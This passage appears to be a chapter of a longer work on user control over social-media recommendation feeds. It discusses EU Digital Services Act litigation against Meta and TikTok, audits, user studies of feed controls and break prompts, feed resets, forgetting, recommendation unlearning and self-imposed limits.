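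## User override: choices that work and last

In the X experiment, researchers chose each participant's feed. Outside an experiment, people who want a different feed have to rely on the service's controls. An override is a user instruction that takes precedence over what the system has inferred and stays in force until the user changes it. Many controls don't meet both conditions.

Consider the woman who has had enough of dieting videos. If she tells an app to stop showing them, her instruction works as an override only if:

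- she can find the control
- using it changes what she sees
- it outranks the interests that the system infers from her behaviour
- it lasts until she changes it
- using it costs her no other function.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. A setting may work but be hidden behind an unlabelled icon. A button may remove the current video and change nothing else. A request to see less of a topic may only lower the topic's score, so that a few evenings of watching outweigh it. A setting may switch itself off overnight. Or a filter may do everything she asked but also hide messages from her friends, so she will probably turn it off.

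### What the Digital Services Act requires

Three articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) deal with such controls. Article 27 applies to online platforms in general and requires them to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters that decide what their recommenders show. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose between them and change their choice at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the service where the ranking happens.

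Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a non-profiled option, such as posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, points out that this applies to each of a platform's recommender systems. A chronological home page is therefore not enough if the same app's short videos come only in a profiled feed. Platforms can still make profiling the default.

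Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) notes that the term "dark pattern" appears in a recital to the Act but not in the article itself. The recital covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so nobody has to prove that a company intended the distortion.

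These rules fit a choice between whole feeds quite well but are much less clear about an instruction within a feed. None of the three articles expressly requires a platform to prioritize a user's request for fewer dieting videos over the time they spend watching them.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had non-profiled feeds when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took their owner Meta to court. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid these feeds behind a logo, and that users who chose them lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. The choice also didn't last, because the apps returned to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved to another section.

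Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the same feed 3,650 times a year. The repeated prompts discussed earlier at least changed nothing unless the user agreed, whereas here the user lost the setting by doing nothing.

Bits of Freedom and other European groups had complained in April 2025 to the regulator in Ireland, where Meta runs its European business. Meta rejected Bits of Freedom's demands, and talks failed. Bits of Freedom then applied to the Amsterdam District Court for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the matter was urgent because the Netherlands would hold parliamentary elections on 29 October.

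The court ruled on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that a person who picks the non-profiled feed generally does so after some thought, whereas moving to another section of the app is not a decision to undo that choice. Having to choose again and again leads to "choice fatigue", and the court treated the automatic reset as a dark pattern. It ordered Meta to do two things for Dutch users within two weeks:

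- keep a user's choice of feed when they move around the platform or close and reopen it
- make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, in Instagram's Reels section, and on Facebook's home page and in its Reels section.

Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* reports that Meta argued both that any measures should apply only until the elections and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. This reads too much into the arguments, since lawyers routinely make conflicting arguments in case one succeeds. Meta did, however, make the changes much sooner than it had estimated, on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

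Meta asked for an extension until 31 January 2026. On 28 October 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the orders until 31 December, as Bits of Freedom reported, so the old design was still in place when the Dutch voted on 29 October.

Meta also appealed against the ruling itself, but withdrew its more fundamental objections before the hearing. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mostly with urgency and penalties in its judgment of 10 March. Meta no longer contested in this appeal that it had broken the DSA, but told the court that it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The judges held that the claims were urgent by nature because they aimed to stop a continuing breach and protect people's freedom to gather information. About 4% of users still had the old interface while Meta dealt with bugs, which the judges considered a small percentage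 but a significant number of people.

They also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and further delay would have cost it nothing more under this order.

The courts enforced some of the conditions for an override and left others alone:

| Condition | What the Dutch courts did |
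|---|---|
| Users can find it | Ordered direct access on the listed screens, but accepted a small downward arrow beside "For you" elsewhere on Instagram |
| It takes effect | Did not examine whether the alternative feed is free of profiling |
| It outranks inferred interest | Held that moving around the app does not cancel a choice of feed, but did not consider requests about topics |
| It lasts | Ordered Meta to keep the choice until the user changes it |
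| It costs no other function | Made no ruling, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to this complaint |

The lack of a ruling on lost functions could matter a good deal in practice. DLA Piper gives the example of users having to return to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages. Under such a design, users have a reason to leave the non-profiled feed each time a friend writes to them, even if their chosen setting never resets.

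Permanently switching feeds also doesn't change which accounts a user follows. As the X experiment showed, someone who switches to a chronological feed may still see much of what the algorithm led them to follow.

The reasoning about navigation could also apply to a user's choices about topics, though no court has yet applied it that way. The football fan who marks betting videos "Not interested" and then watches three of them on a bad evening has not decided to withdraw his instruction either.

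In May 2026, Bits of Freedom said that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The appeal was still pending that summer. Fabbri expects that a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rest of the EU reads Articles 27 and 38, while a ruling for Meta might return Dutch users to the version that everyone else in the EU has. In the meantime, Bits of Freedom has done much of the checking itself. Its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) says that its staff had used Meta's platforms more in recent months than ever before, to see whether the company was carrying out the orders.

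### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

Many people like their feed apart from one topic, and a chronological feed is a clumsy remedy for them. They need an instruction that works inside the profiled feed.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Act. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when this means an endless stream of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to reduce them effectively, and the Commission thinks TikTok did neither adequately.

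Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that they examined some 20,000 videos and consulted mental health professionals and specialists in the design of such systems. In the Commission's view, TikTok's measures for diversifying the feed are ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "Not interested" stops working after a while. The press release, as quoted in *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), attributes this last failure to the algorithm putting viewing time ahead of the user's choice to see less of something.

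The Commission wants TikTok to:

- rely more on users' explicit preferences
- stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations
- make its controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). The company says it gives users direct and intuitive control. It can now examine the evidence and respond. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

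The Commission keeps its exact testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which makes its claims hard for outsiders to check. The cloned-account audit described earlier partly supports those claims. After accounts used "Not interested" on a topic and then started watching it again, the topic came back in five of fifteen runs. Viewing time seems to outweigh the button sometimes, but not always within 200 videos.

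The effect of a button can wear off like this if the system treats each press as one more piece of evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that pressing "Not interested" lowers a topic's score by 2 points and watching a video on it to the end raises the score by 0.1. Twenty videos would cancel the press, and a person might watch that many in a week without changing their mind. If the press instead limited the topic to, say, one video in a hundred until the user lifted the limit, watching more videos could not weaken it. X already treats blocking an author this way, but not "Not interested".

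The Commission's proposal to stop using viewing time is both more drastic and less complete than a ceiling. It would stop a video left running while the user answers the door from counting as interest, but it would also leave TikTok with little information about people who never like, share or follow anything. Likes would still count, so a teenager who likes sad videos could end up in the same stream. A rule that explicit instructions override all inferences would address the complaint more directly, and TikTok could still use viewing time for topics on which the user has given no instruction.

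Such a rule depends on videos being labelled correctly. The woman who bans dieting videos may want to keep those about recovering from an eating disorder, and software could easily give both the same label.

Lisa Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, doubts that correcting platforms one at a time is enough and argues for clear, binding design rules, because many leading platforms share the features that the Commission objects to. Martin reports that the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, includes one such rule. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and Martin reports that officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired it.

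### What auditors check

Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first published reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. Two large accounting firms did the audits, EY for the first three platforms and KPMG for TikTok. They followed a general assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once.

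These methods suit a ledger, where a check that works today will normally work tomorrow, but a recommender may retrain every day. YouTube's auditors changed the settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the user's choice had an influence, but they did not report how large it was. KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period because it lacked the evidence to assess every change to the recommenders. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received a negative conclusion where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed on evidence that was no stronger.

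In nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY's auditors found that the control for choosing a recommender was "directly and easily accessible from the online interface". In October 2025, the Amsterdam court found that it was not, in places including Facebook's home page. Meta may have changed its design between the audits and the ruling, but it is at least as likely that the auditors and the judges meant different things by "easily". The auditors also recorded that users could change their choice at any time, which was true, but the setting reset itself every time the app closed.

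Solarova and colleagues recommend sock-puppet tests as a supplement. Some of them run such tests, so they have a professional interest in the idea, but the method suits the problem. An auditor could select the non-profiled feed, close the app and see which feed appears the next day. To test a request to see less of a topic, the auditor would keep using the account for several weeks and watch the unwanted videos on some evenings.

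Platforms' own risk reports have a similar gap. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows that in its 2025 report, TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by what happens to those people's feeds. TikTok also supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos removed for breaking the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but these figures don't cover repetitive streams of permitted videos, which are a separate problem. Martin mentions an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, according to which TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without the design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok could probably improve on its current measures by using such a group to test what the changes do.

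### If hardly anyone uses the controls

One objection is that most people never change their settings. Some of the best figures come from company documents that emerged in American lawsuits. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that often fewer than 2% of minors on Meta's platforms and TikTok adopted safety tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional break reminders.

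These tools limit how long people use an app, so the figures may not apply to choosing a feed. The figures also come from tools that companies had reasons to keep weak. TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. A tool held to that limit is unlikely to attract people who want to halve their use.

There is little public data on which feed users choose. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for contractors to help it learn how often users switch to a non-profiled feed or adjust their recommendations. In the X experiment, 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed before the study began, which is far above 2%. The study recruited only active users, so the share among all users may be lower.

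Low uptake is also hard to interpret, because each unmet condition stops some people who want the control from using it. Suppose 30 of every 100 users would prefer a non-profiled feed. If half of them find the setting, and a third of those are willing to choose it again every time they open the app, five end up using it. The operator could truthfully report that only 5% of users choose the option, although 30% would prefer it. Making the choice permanent would triple uptake to 15% without changing anyone's preferences.

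The Dutch orders make it possible to check this sort of reasoning. Meta could compare the share of Dutch users on the non-profiled feed before and after 6 January 2026, or the Netherlands with Belgium. The 4% who kept the old interface until mid-March would be a better comparison group if Meta picked them at random.

If only 3% of people used a control that met all five conditions, it would still be worth having for them, and on a service with 100 million users that would be three million people. But it wouldn't help the other 97%, some of whom may be stuck without having noticed, so the default matters more for them than any setting.

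Changing the default also has problems. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. A non-profiled default would suit some users but annoy others, who would need an override as much as people do now. The narrower rule in the proposed KIDS Act may be easier to defend because it would change what counts as evidence of a child's interest but leave personalisation in place.

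### Controls that come to the user

Another reply to the objection is to put controls where people are already looking. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, built a mock-up of a TikTok-like app and discussed it with 19 people. Its sliders let users decide how much weight the system gives to each of five kinds of data:

- demographics
- search history
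- behaviour such as clicks and viewing time
- interests the user has stated
- the activity of friends and similar users.

A coloured icon on each video shows which kind of data contributed most to the recommendation, so someone who lowers the weight of behavioural data can see whether the feed responds. A diary also links what users did to later changes in their recommendations.

The sliders come close to letting users decide whether stated interests outrank inferred ones, and the icons would make it easier to spot a control that does nothing. Participants said the features helped them understand and influence the system. But they were reacting to a design with no real recommender behind it, in a single session, and people who like a slider in an interview may not keep using it.

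In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a tool closer to everyday use, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. The extension turns each preference into a short list of descriptions and, when it is unclear whether a video fits, asks the user while the video is playing. It also detects possible signs of regret. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest a preference for avoiding video games. It also periodically summarises what the person has been watching.

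Compass then changes the feed in two ways. It adds and removes videos on the page, so the user sees a result at once. It also sends YouTube simulated viewing behaviour that matches the user's stated preferences. This workaround is needed because the recommender learns mainly from behaviour, so a stated preference has little effect on its own.

In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used the full version and the rest used one in which they had to take the initiative themselves:

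| Measure | Full Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined their preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

An average of 0.14 is what a single refinement among seven people would give. These people had volunteered for a study about controlling their feeds and had the tool installed in their browser, yet they hardly used it. Similar people used nearly the same tool often when they did not have to seek it out, so low use of a control is poor evidence that people are content.

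With so few participants, the exact percentages mean little, and ten days is too short to tell whether people would keep answering the questions or start dismissing them. A prompt to reflect is also a nudge. Compass suggests preferences based on what it has recorded, and someone who accepts every suggestion may end up with a feed that reflects those suggestions more than their own judgement. This seems less worrying than if YouTube made the suggestions, because the extension earns nothing from longer viewing and users can reduce how often it interrupts them.

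### Tools from outside the platform

Compass did all this without YouTube's cooperation. Other outside tools include blockers, which remove parts of a page, and independent rankers, which reorder a feed by rules the user or a third party chooses. These tools can satisfy the condition that platforms are most reluctant to meet. If a blocker removes every betting post before it appears, the platform's view of the football fan's interests no longer determines whether he sees them.

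Outside tools also offer an answer to low uptake, because people can use a tool that someone else maintains. Barua and colleagues note that on platforms that support custom feeds, only a small fraction of users ever build one. Gamba and colleagues describe how a small group of volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of rules for recognising advertisements. Anyone could read the list, dispute an entry, or copy the whole list and run a different version. One estimate put the users of Adblock Plus alone at about 100 million by the late 2010s. Nearly all of them just installed a blocker and left the details to others. A list of dieting or betting accounts could work in much the same way.

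Such tools work only as long as software that others control allows it. A browser extension can't change what appears in a phone app, where many people do most of their scrolling. Websites can also work against these tools. Publishers on roughly 6% to 7% of high-traffic sites used specialised software to detect ad blockers, and volunteers then wrote new rules to avoid detection. Google's redesign of Chrome's extension system did more lasting damage to blockers than this detection software did.

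Gamba and colleagues argue that routes of this kind are hard to reopen once closed. They say users can collectively challenge how a technology works only while they can observe what it does, have some infrastructure its owner doesn't control, and have a forum where objections count. Ad blocking met all three conditions at first. The volunteers could see which domains served advertisements, browsers let any extension stop a request, and disputes about the list took place in public. In Chrome, the redesign removed much of the independent infrastructure but left the lists intact.

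Feeds are harder for users to override than advertising ever was. Outsiders have no access to the models that rank posts or to the pool of posts they choose from, so an independent ranker can usually only reorder what the platform has already selected. If several of these supports disappear at once, Gamba and colleagues expect rebuilding them to be far harder than defending them would have been, because people would have nothing left to start from.

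Gamba and colleagues see the same question arising for AI agents, which could in principle reorder a feed according to a user's instructions. The main protocol that connects such agents to other services now belongs to an industry foundation. Platform providers make up the foundation's governing board, and organisations representing users have no formal standing there. Gamba and colleagues think these arrangements are recent enough to change.

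Their evidence is four histories, which they admit can't establish what caused what. Chrome's new rules also had a security rationale, and Firefox and Brave still let blockers work in full. The evidence therefore seems to justify "hard to reopen" but not "impossible". The Dutch case is a small example of a route that did reopen. Bits of Freedom could rely on a law and object in court, and about nine months after its first complaint, Dutch users could keep a chronological feed. Users in the other 26 member states still don't have that setting, although the same law applies there.

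## Interruption, resets and forgetting

An override is useful to people who know what they want to change, but someone who has been scrolling for two hours may want a change without knowing which one. Three other measures require less of the user. An interruption briefly stops the stream of posts, a reset clears the profile, and forgetting reduces the weight of signals as they age, so that recent behaviour counts for more.

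Interruptions, resets and forgetting have different effects, though a service could call any of them a fresh start. If a woman who is tired of dieting videos takes a ten-minute break, the service still recommends them when she returns. A reset removes them at once, though they may come back within days. Forgetting removes them gradually, and only if she stops watching them.

### Breaks and stopping points

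A feed with infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom, so it never ends. With autoplay, the next video starts by itself. Both make continuing the default, so the user has to decide to stop. A break reminder interrupts the stream, but the user can usually dismiss it with a tap. A stopping point, such as the end of a feed limited to thirty posts, makes stopping the default because the user has to ask for more.

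Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, compared three ways of interrupting scrolling on the phones of 104 people over a week. After someone had scrolled for 15 minutes without a pause on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts, an app chose one of the three at random. The first was a pop-up that suggested a break. The second vibrated the phone with pulses that grew stronger and closer together. The third scattered dark spots over the screen, and the number of spots reached 3,000 after three and a half minutes.

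| Interruption | Median time until the person stopped | Scrolling again within five minutes | Median time to the next recorded session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 12.5% | 4.3 hours |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 14.4% | 3.2 hours |
| Dark spots | 56 seconds | 14.2% | 3.3 hours |

The design explains part of the difference in speed. The pop-up appeared all at once, while 90% of the spots arrived in the last thirty seconds, so most people stopped while the screen was still fairly clear. Impulsive people rated the pop-up as the most effective of the three. The type of interruption made little difference for people who were not impulsive.

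These figures don't show how much effect the interruptions had, because every long session had one and some people would have stopped soon anyway. Participants also had a small reason to stop, because they earned £0.50 for each questionnaire they filled in and it appeared only after they stopped scrolling. The app recorded no sessions shorter than 15 minutes, so people probably returned sooner than the table suggests.

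TikTok has made the comparison this study lacks, according to court documents collected by Chapman and Steinberg. The company gave its screen-time tools to some users and not others, and found that the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Users whom TikTok predicted to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day, so ten minutes would be about a tenth of their use, but only 4% for a teenager who spends four hours a day on the app. The figures come from expert reports for the people suing TikTok, and the defendants say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

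The same documents show how much defaults matter. From January 2024 to January 2025, between 77% and 91% of users had daily limit reminders, which TikTok had switched on for everyone in 2023. Only about 1.5% had screen-time breaks and at most 1.8% had sleep reminders, although between 20% and 59% had told TikTok they wanted more tools of this kind. However, an undated internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos telling them to take a break, and concluded that most were not taking one. Some of these users may have closed the app straight away, which would mean the video had worked.

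Removing autoplay and endless recommendations doesn't necessarily reduce viewing time. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) gave a substitute YouTube app to 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. The Explore version opened with an unlimited list of recommendations and autoplayed the next video. The Focus version opened with a search box, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and had no autoplay. People used each version for a week and spent a median of 117 minutes in Explore and 145 in Focus. They started fewer videos in Focus but watched each for longer, and felt that the time fitted their goals better.

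The app's recommendations were not personalised, so they were probably less tempting than YouTube's, and removing YouTube's might save more time. But time saved is only a partial measure of what people want. When Lukoff and colleagues asked 606 YouTube users what they would like to change, 37% of the goals were about spending less time and 51% were about watching different things.

A break also leaves the user's profile unchanged, and may even add false data to it. In a system that treats leaving a video within seven seconds as a sign of dislike, like the one behind *RECAP*, a pop-up that makes someone leave could register as dislike of the video on screen. The service can avoid this by ignoring the interrupted video. It can also stop sending notifications that bring people back. According to an internal Instagram presentation cited by Chapman and Steinberg, notifications triggered 33% of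 teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m.

### The findings on addictive design

On 6 February 2026, nine months before its findings on rabbit holes, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It considers the time-management tools ineffective because they are "easy to dismiss" and add little friction.

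The Commission reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it also criticises the time-management tools that Meta switches on by default for teenagers, because they too are easy to dismiss. Parental controls work only if parents have the technical skill and time to understand them.

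The Commission wants effective screen-time breaks and recommender changes from both Meta and TikTok, and it wants Meta's recommender to focus less on engagement. It also wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. It wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll "over time", which could mean after a period of scrolling or gradually across the service.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. TikTok also argues that it already offers sleep reminders and other wellbeing tools, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok accused of breaching EU digital safety rules*. This doesn't address the Commission's complaint that such tools don't work well enough. Meta has the right to examine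 the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

Both sets of findings are preliminary, and final decisions may be slow. Cecilia Isola, who researches platform law, told Stokel-Walker that appeals in earlier cases had taken a year or more. The law also may not support everything the Commission wants. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and argues that they make more sense as strategy and symbolism.

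Isola writes that the planned Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give consumers accessible and effective controls for disabling autoplay and infinite scroll. This would be weaker than switching the features off by default. If people used these controls as rarely as they use TikTok's optional breaks, fewer than one user in fifty would use them. Switching the features off by default would affect nearly everyone, including people who like autoplay and would have to turn it back on.

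The evidence for either change is weaker than the Commission's confidence suggests. In *SwitchTube*, people without autoplay watched for longer. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which disabling infinite scroll and similar features reduced distraction by 21%. That is encouraging, but distraction isn't a measure of compulsive use. Platforms could test either change on randomly chosen users and report its effect on night-time use and on how often people try and fail to stop.

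### What a reset deletes and keeps

Instagram's reset, which Meta announced in November 2024, clears the recommendations in the main feed, Reels and Explore, and the app then starts learning again from what the user does. The reset doesn't remove followed accounts or delete the data that Meta holds, though the app prompts the user to review the accounts they follow. TikTok's refresh, introduced in March 2023, makes the For You feed behave as it would for a new account but keeps the user's followed accounts and settings. Keeping the settings is sensible, since someone who has filtered out dieting words presumably still wants the filter.

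The first clicks after a reset have a large effect. In the two-topic urn, a reset puts the count back to one click for each topic. If the user then clicks on a post about A, A's share rises to two-thirds, and a second click raises it to three-quarters. Someone who clears a feed full of betting and then watches two betting videos out of habit has undone much of the reset. A real feed has far more than two topics and moves more slowly, but in the cloned-account audit, 200 videos were enough for one topic to fill about 40% of a new TikTok account's feed. This may be why the Commission found that refreshing TikTok's feed helps only briefly.

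In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. They ask platforms to let minors reset their recommended feeds completely and permanently, to prioritise minors' explicit signals over their behaviour, and to turn off autoplay and push notifications by default. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the Act.

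"Permanently" probably means that the old signals must not return, not that the feed must never adapt again. An auditor could check whether the old topic grows faster in a reset account than in a new one that behaves identically. Both accounts should follow nobody, or the same people, because followed accounts could bring the topic back even after a perfect reset.

### An urn that forgets

In the urn that keeps every click, a user with 900 clicks on A and 100 on B who starts clicking only on B needs about 2,780 recommendations to bring B up to half the feed. Suppose instead that every click loses half its weight over the next 100 recommendations. For a user who clicks on everything, the total weight levels off when each new click exactly replaces what the old ones lose:

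total × (1 − 2^(−1/100)) = 1, so total ≈ 145

If A has 90% of the feed, the weights are about 130 for A and 14.5 for B. The user now ignores A and clicks only on B. Both weights keep shrinking, but B's gains 1 with every click. Treating the process as smooth and following its average course, B reaches half the feed after n recommendations, where

(2^(n/100) − 1) × 100/ln 2 = 130 × ln(130/14.5) + (130 − 14.5)

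This gives an n of about 190. The user has to click about 47 posts on B and scroll past about 145 on A, compared with 800 and almost 2,000 before. Someone who sees ten posts a day does this in under three weeks instead of nine months.

Forgetting alone doesn't change the mix. If the user ignores every post, both weights halve together and A keeps 90% of the feed. Forgetting does let new clicks change the mix faster, which also makes a relapse quicker. At the halfway point, where both weights are about 34, ten clicks in a row on A would raise its share to about 57%. In the urn without forgetting, the same clicks would raise it to 50.3%.

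Forgetting also has a drawback for users who aren't trying to leave a topic. If a user likes both topics equally and clicks on every post, the urn that keeps all clicks eventually settles on some mix. With forgetting, the mix keeps drifting at random until one topic has almost disappeared and the user has few chances to click on it. In the long run, a single topic takes over. With a half-life of 100 recommendations, this is slow, because the expected product of the two shares takes about 14,500 recommendations to halve, or ten weeks at 200 posts a day. A shorter half-life would speed it up. Showing a few posts at random would prevent a complete takeover.

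Letting inferred interests fade makes it easier for users to leave a topic, but an override such as "no betting posts" should not fade. Fading can also discard seasonal interests, since a skier who ignores snow reports in July may want them in December.

*Living Dashboards* (An, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents software that handles a similar problem for business dashboards. Unused charts shrink and fade, then recover when someone clicks on them. Faded charts stay accessible, and the software can't remove one without the user's approval. One person interviewed for the project used only half of her dashboards but kept the rest for occasional reference, so low use didn't mean she no longer wanted them. A feed could likewise list the interests that are fading and let the user restore or delete each one.

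The twelve people in the user study used either this software or a version that didn't adapt. Fading helped them concentrate on one chart but annoyed them when they had to compare several. The study provides little evidence about feeds, where users can't see what has faded unless the service lists it.

### Removing a user's data from a trained model

A reset can clear the history that a recommender uses but leave traces of it in the model. In matrix factorisation, for example, a user's ratings of a hundred films slightly change the vectors of all hundred, and deleting the user's own vector doesn't reverse those changes. Recommendation unlearning methods are designed to remove this influence.

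The most reliable way to remove a user's influence from a model is to delete their data and retrain from scratch, but a large service can't do this for every request. A method that needs less computation splits the training data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove a user whose data is in one part, the company retrains only that part's model and whatever combines the ten. This saves less computation if many requests arrive together and affect every part.

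Splitting the data also harms a recommender more than most other software, because recommenders work by comparing similar people, and a random split separates those people. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation Unlearning*, therefore keep similar users or items together when they divide the data. Other methods skip the retraining and instead estimate how the deleted data changed the model's numbers, then subtract that effect. This is faster, but some of the deleted data's influence may remain.

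The standard way to check that data has been removed is to compare the model with one trained from scratch without that data. If unlearning has worked, the two should make nearly the same recommendations. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining for every request, so researchers make this comparison only for a sample. They also use membership inference, in which a program predicts from a model's output whether a given person's data was in the training set. If researchers test the program on 1,000 people whose data was removed and 1,000 whose data was never included, and it classifies only half of them correctly, it does no better than chance. A better program might still tell the two groups apart, so passing this test doesn't prove that the data has been fully removed. People outside the company usually can't run either check.

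For someone who wants to leave a topic, unlearning probably matters less than a reset. A person's click history strongly affects their own feed but barely affects a model trained on millions of people. If the service keeps that history and feeds it into the cleaned model, the dieting videos will stay. Unlearning is more useful for privacy, or when many people withdraw data that the recommender helped to produce. Even then, it doesn't remove the clicks of other users who saw different posts because of that data.

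### Undoing a follow

Resets, forgetting and unlearning change what the system has recorded or learned, while an interruption mostly stops adding to it. Users' follows, contacts, habits and beliefs remain. For example, resetting people's profile data after the X experiment would not have made them unfollow the accounts they began to follow during it.

Follows are the easiest of these to undo because the service already stores them. It could also log the date of each follow, whether the user found the account through a recommended post, a search or a friend, and how often the feed had shown the account beforehand. The woman who is giving up dieting videos could then ask for every account she had followed from a recommendation in the past two years. If there were sixty, she might unfollow fifty at once, keep the friends she had made, and mute the rest for a month before deciding. The service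 could also let her restore her follow list from an earlier date.

The log of where follows came from has to remain available after a reset. If clearing the history also deletes the log, users lose the information they need to undo those follows just when it would be most useful. A service could offer the review before it clears anything, or store the log separately and bar the recommender from using it. Some users will prefer to delete the log too, and they should be able to.

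The log couldn't show which follows the feed had caused, since the woman might have found some of those accounts anyway. It also couldn't undo contacts in the same way, because the other members of a group chat would see her leave, and she may not want to lose touch with them. A log of prompted follows might still help her understand how her surroundings had changed, but it would not stop her from counting calories.

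### When leaving is too easy

An easier exit was an improvement in the cases so far, but an exit that takes one tap may defeat a limit that people set to hold themselves to a decision. Lukoff and colleagues give the example of Apple's Screen Time, which lets people tap "Ignore Limit" when their time is up. They report that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but that people often get frustrated and abandon them. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, limits that people mostly couldn't override immediately kept working for twelve weeks.

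*SwitchTube* complicates this. In its third version, Switch, people could move between Explore and Focus whenever they liked, at no cost. If easy exits always defeated limits, Switch should have served people's goals worse than Focus, which had no such exit. The median ratings, out of 7, were:

| Version | Feeling of control | Satisfaction | Fit with personal goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
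| Focus | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Switch | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Switch was clearly better than Focus only for satisfaction, as the other two differences could be due to chance. But the free exit showed no sign of doing harm. People switched a median of 8.5 times in the week. Many began in Focus, found what they had come for, and then moved to Explore to look around. Lukoff and colleagues think this worked because Focus kept distractions off the screen at the start, so people didn't have to resist them.

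The result may not carry over to stronger temptations. Everyone used Switch last, after two weeks of practice, and the recommendations were not personalised. Nobody was trying to give up something they felt unable to resist. A switch would let the football fan turn betting posts back on during match days, when betting is most tempting.

A sports fan who wants to avoid betting posts needs a limit that he can tighten immediately but loosen only after a delay. A service could block the posts as soon as he asks but wait 24 hours before lifting the block, which is long enough for a match to end. It could also let him choose the delay in advance. The delay should apply only to limits that users set for themselves. A platform that made people wait a day to leave its profiled feed would be using the delay to keep them there.

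## Limits on changing what users want

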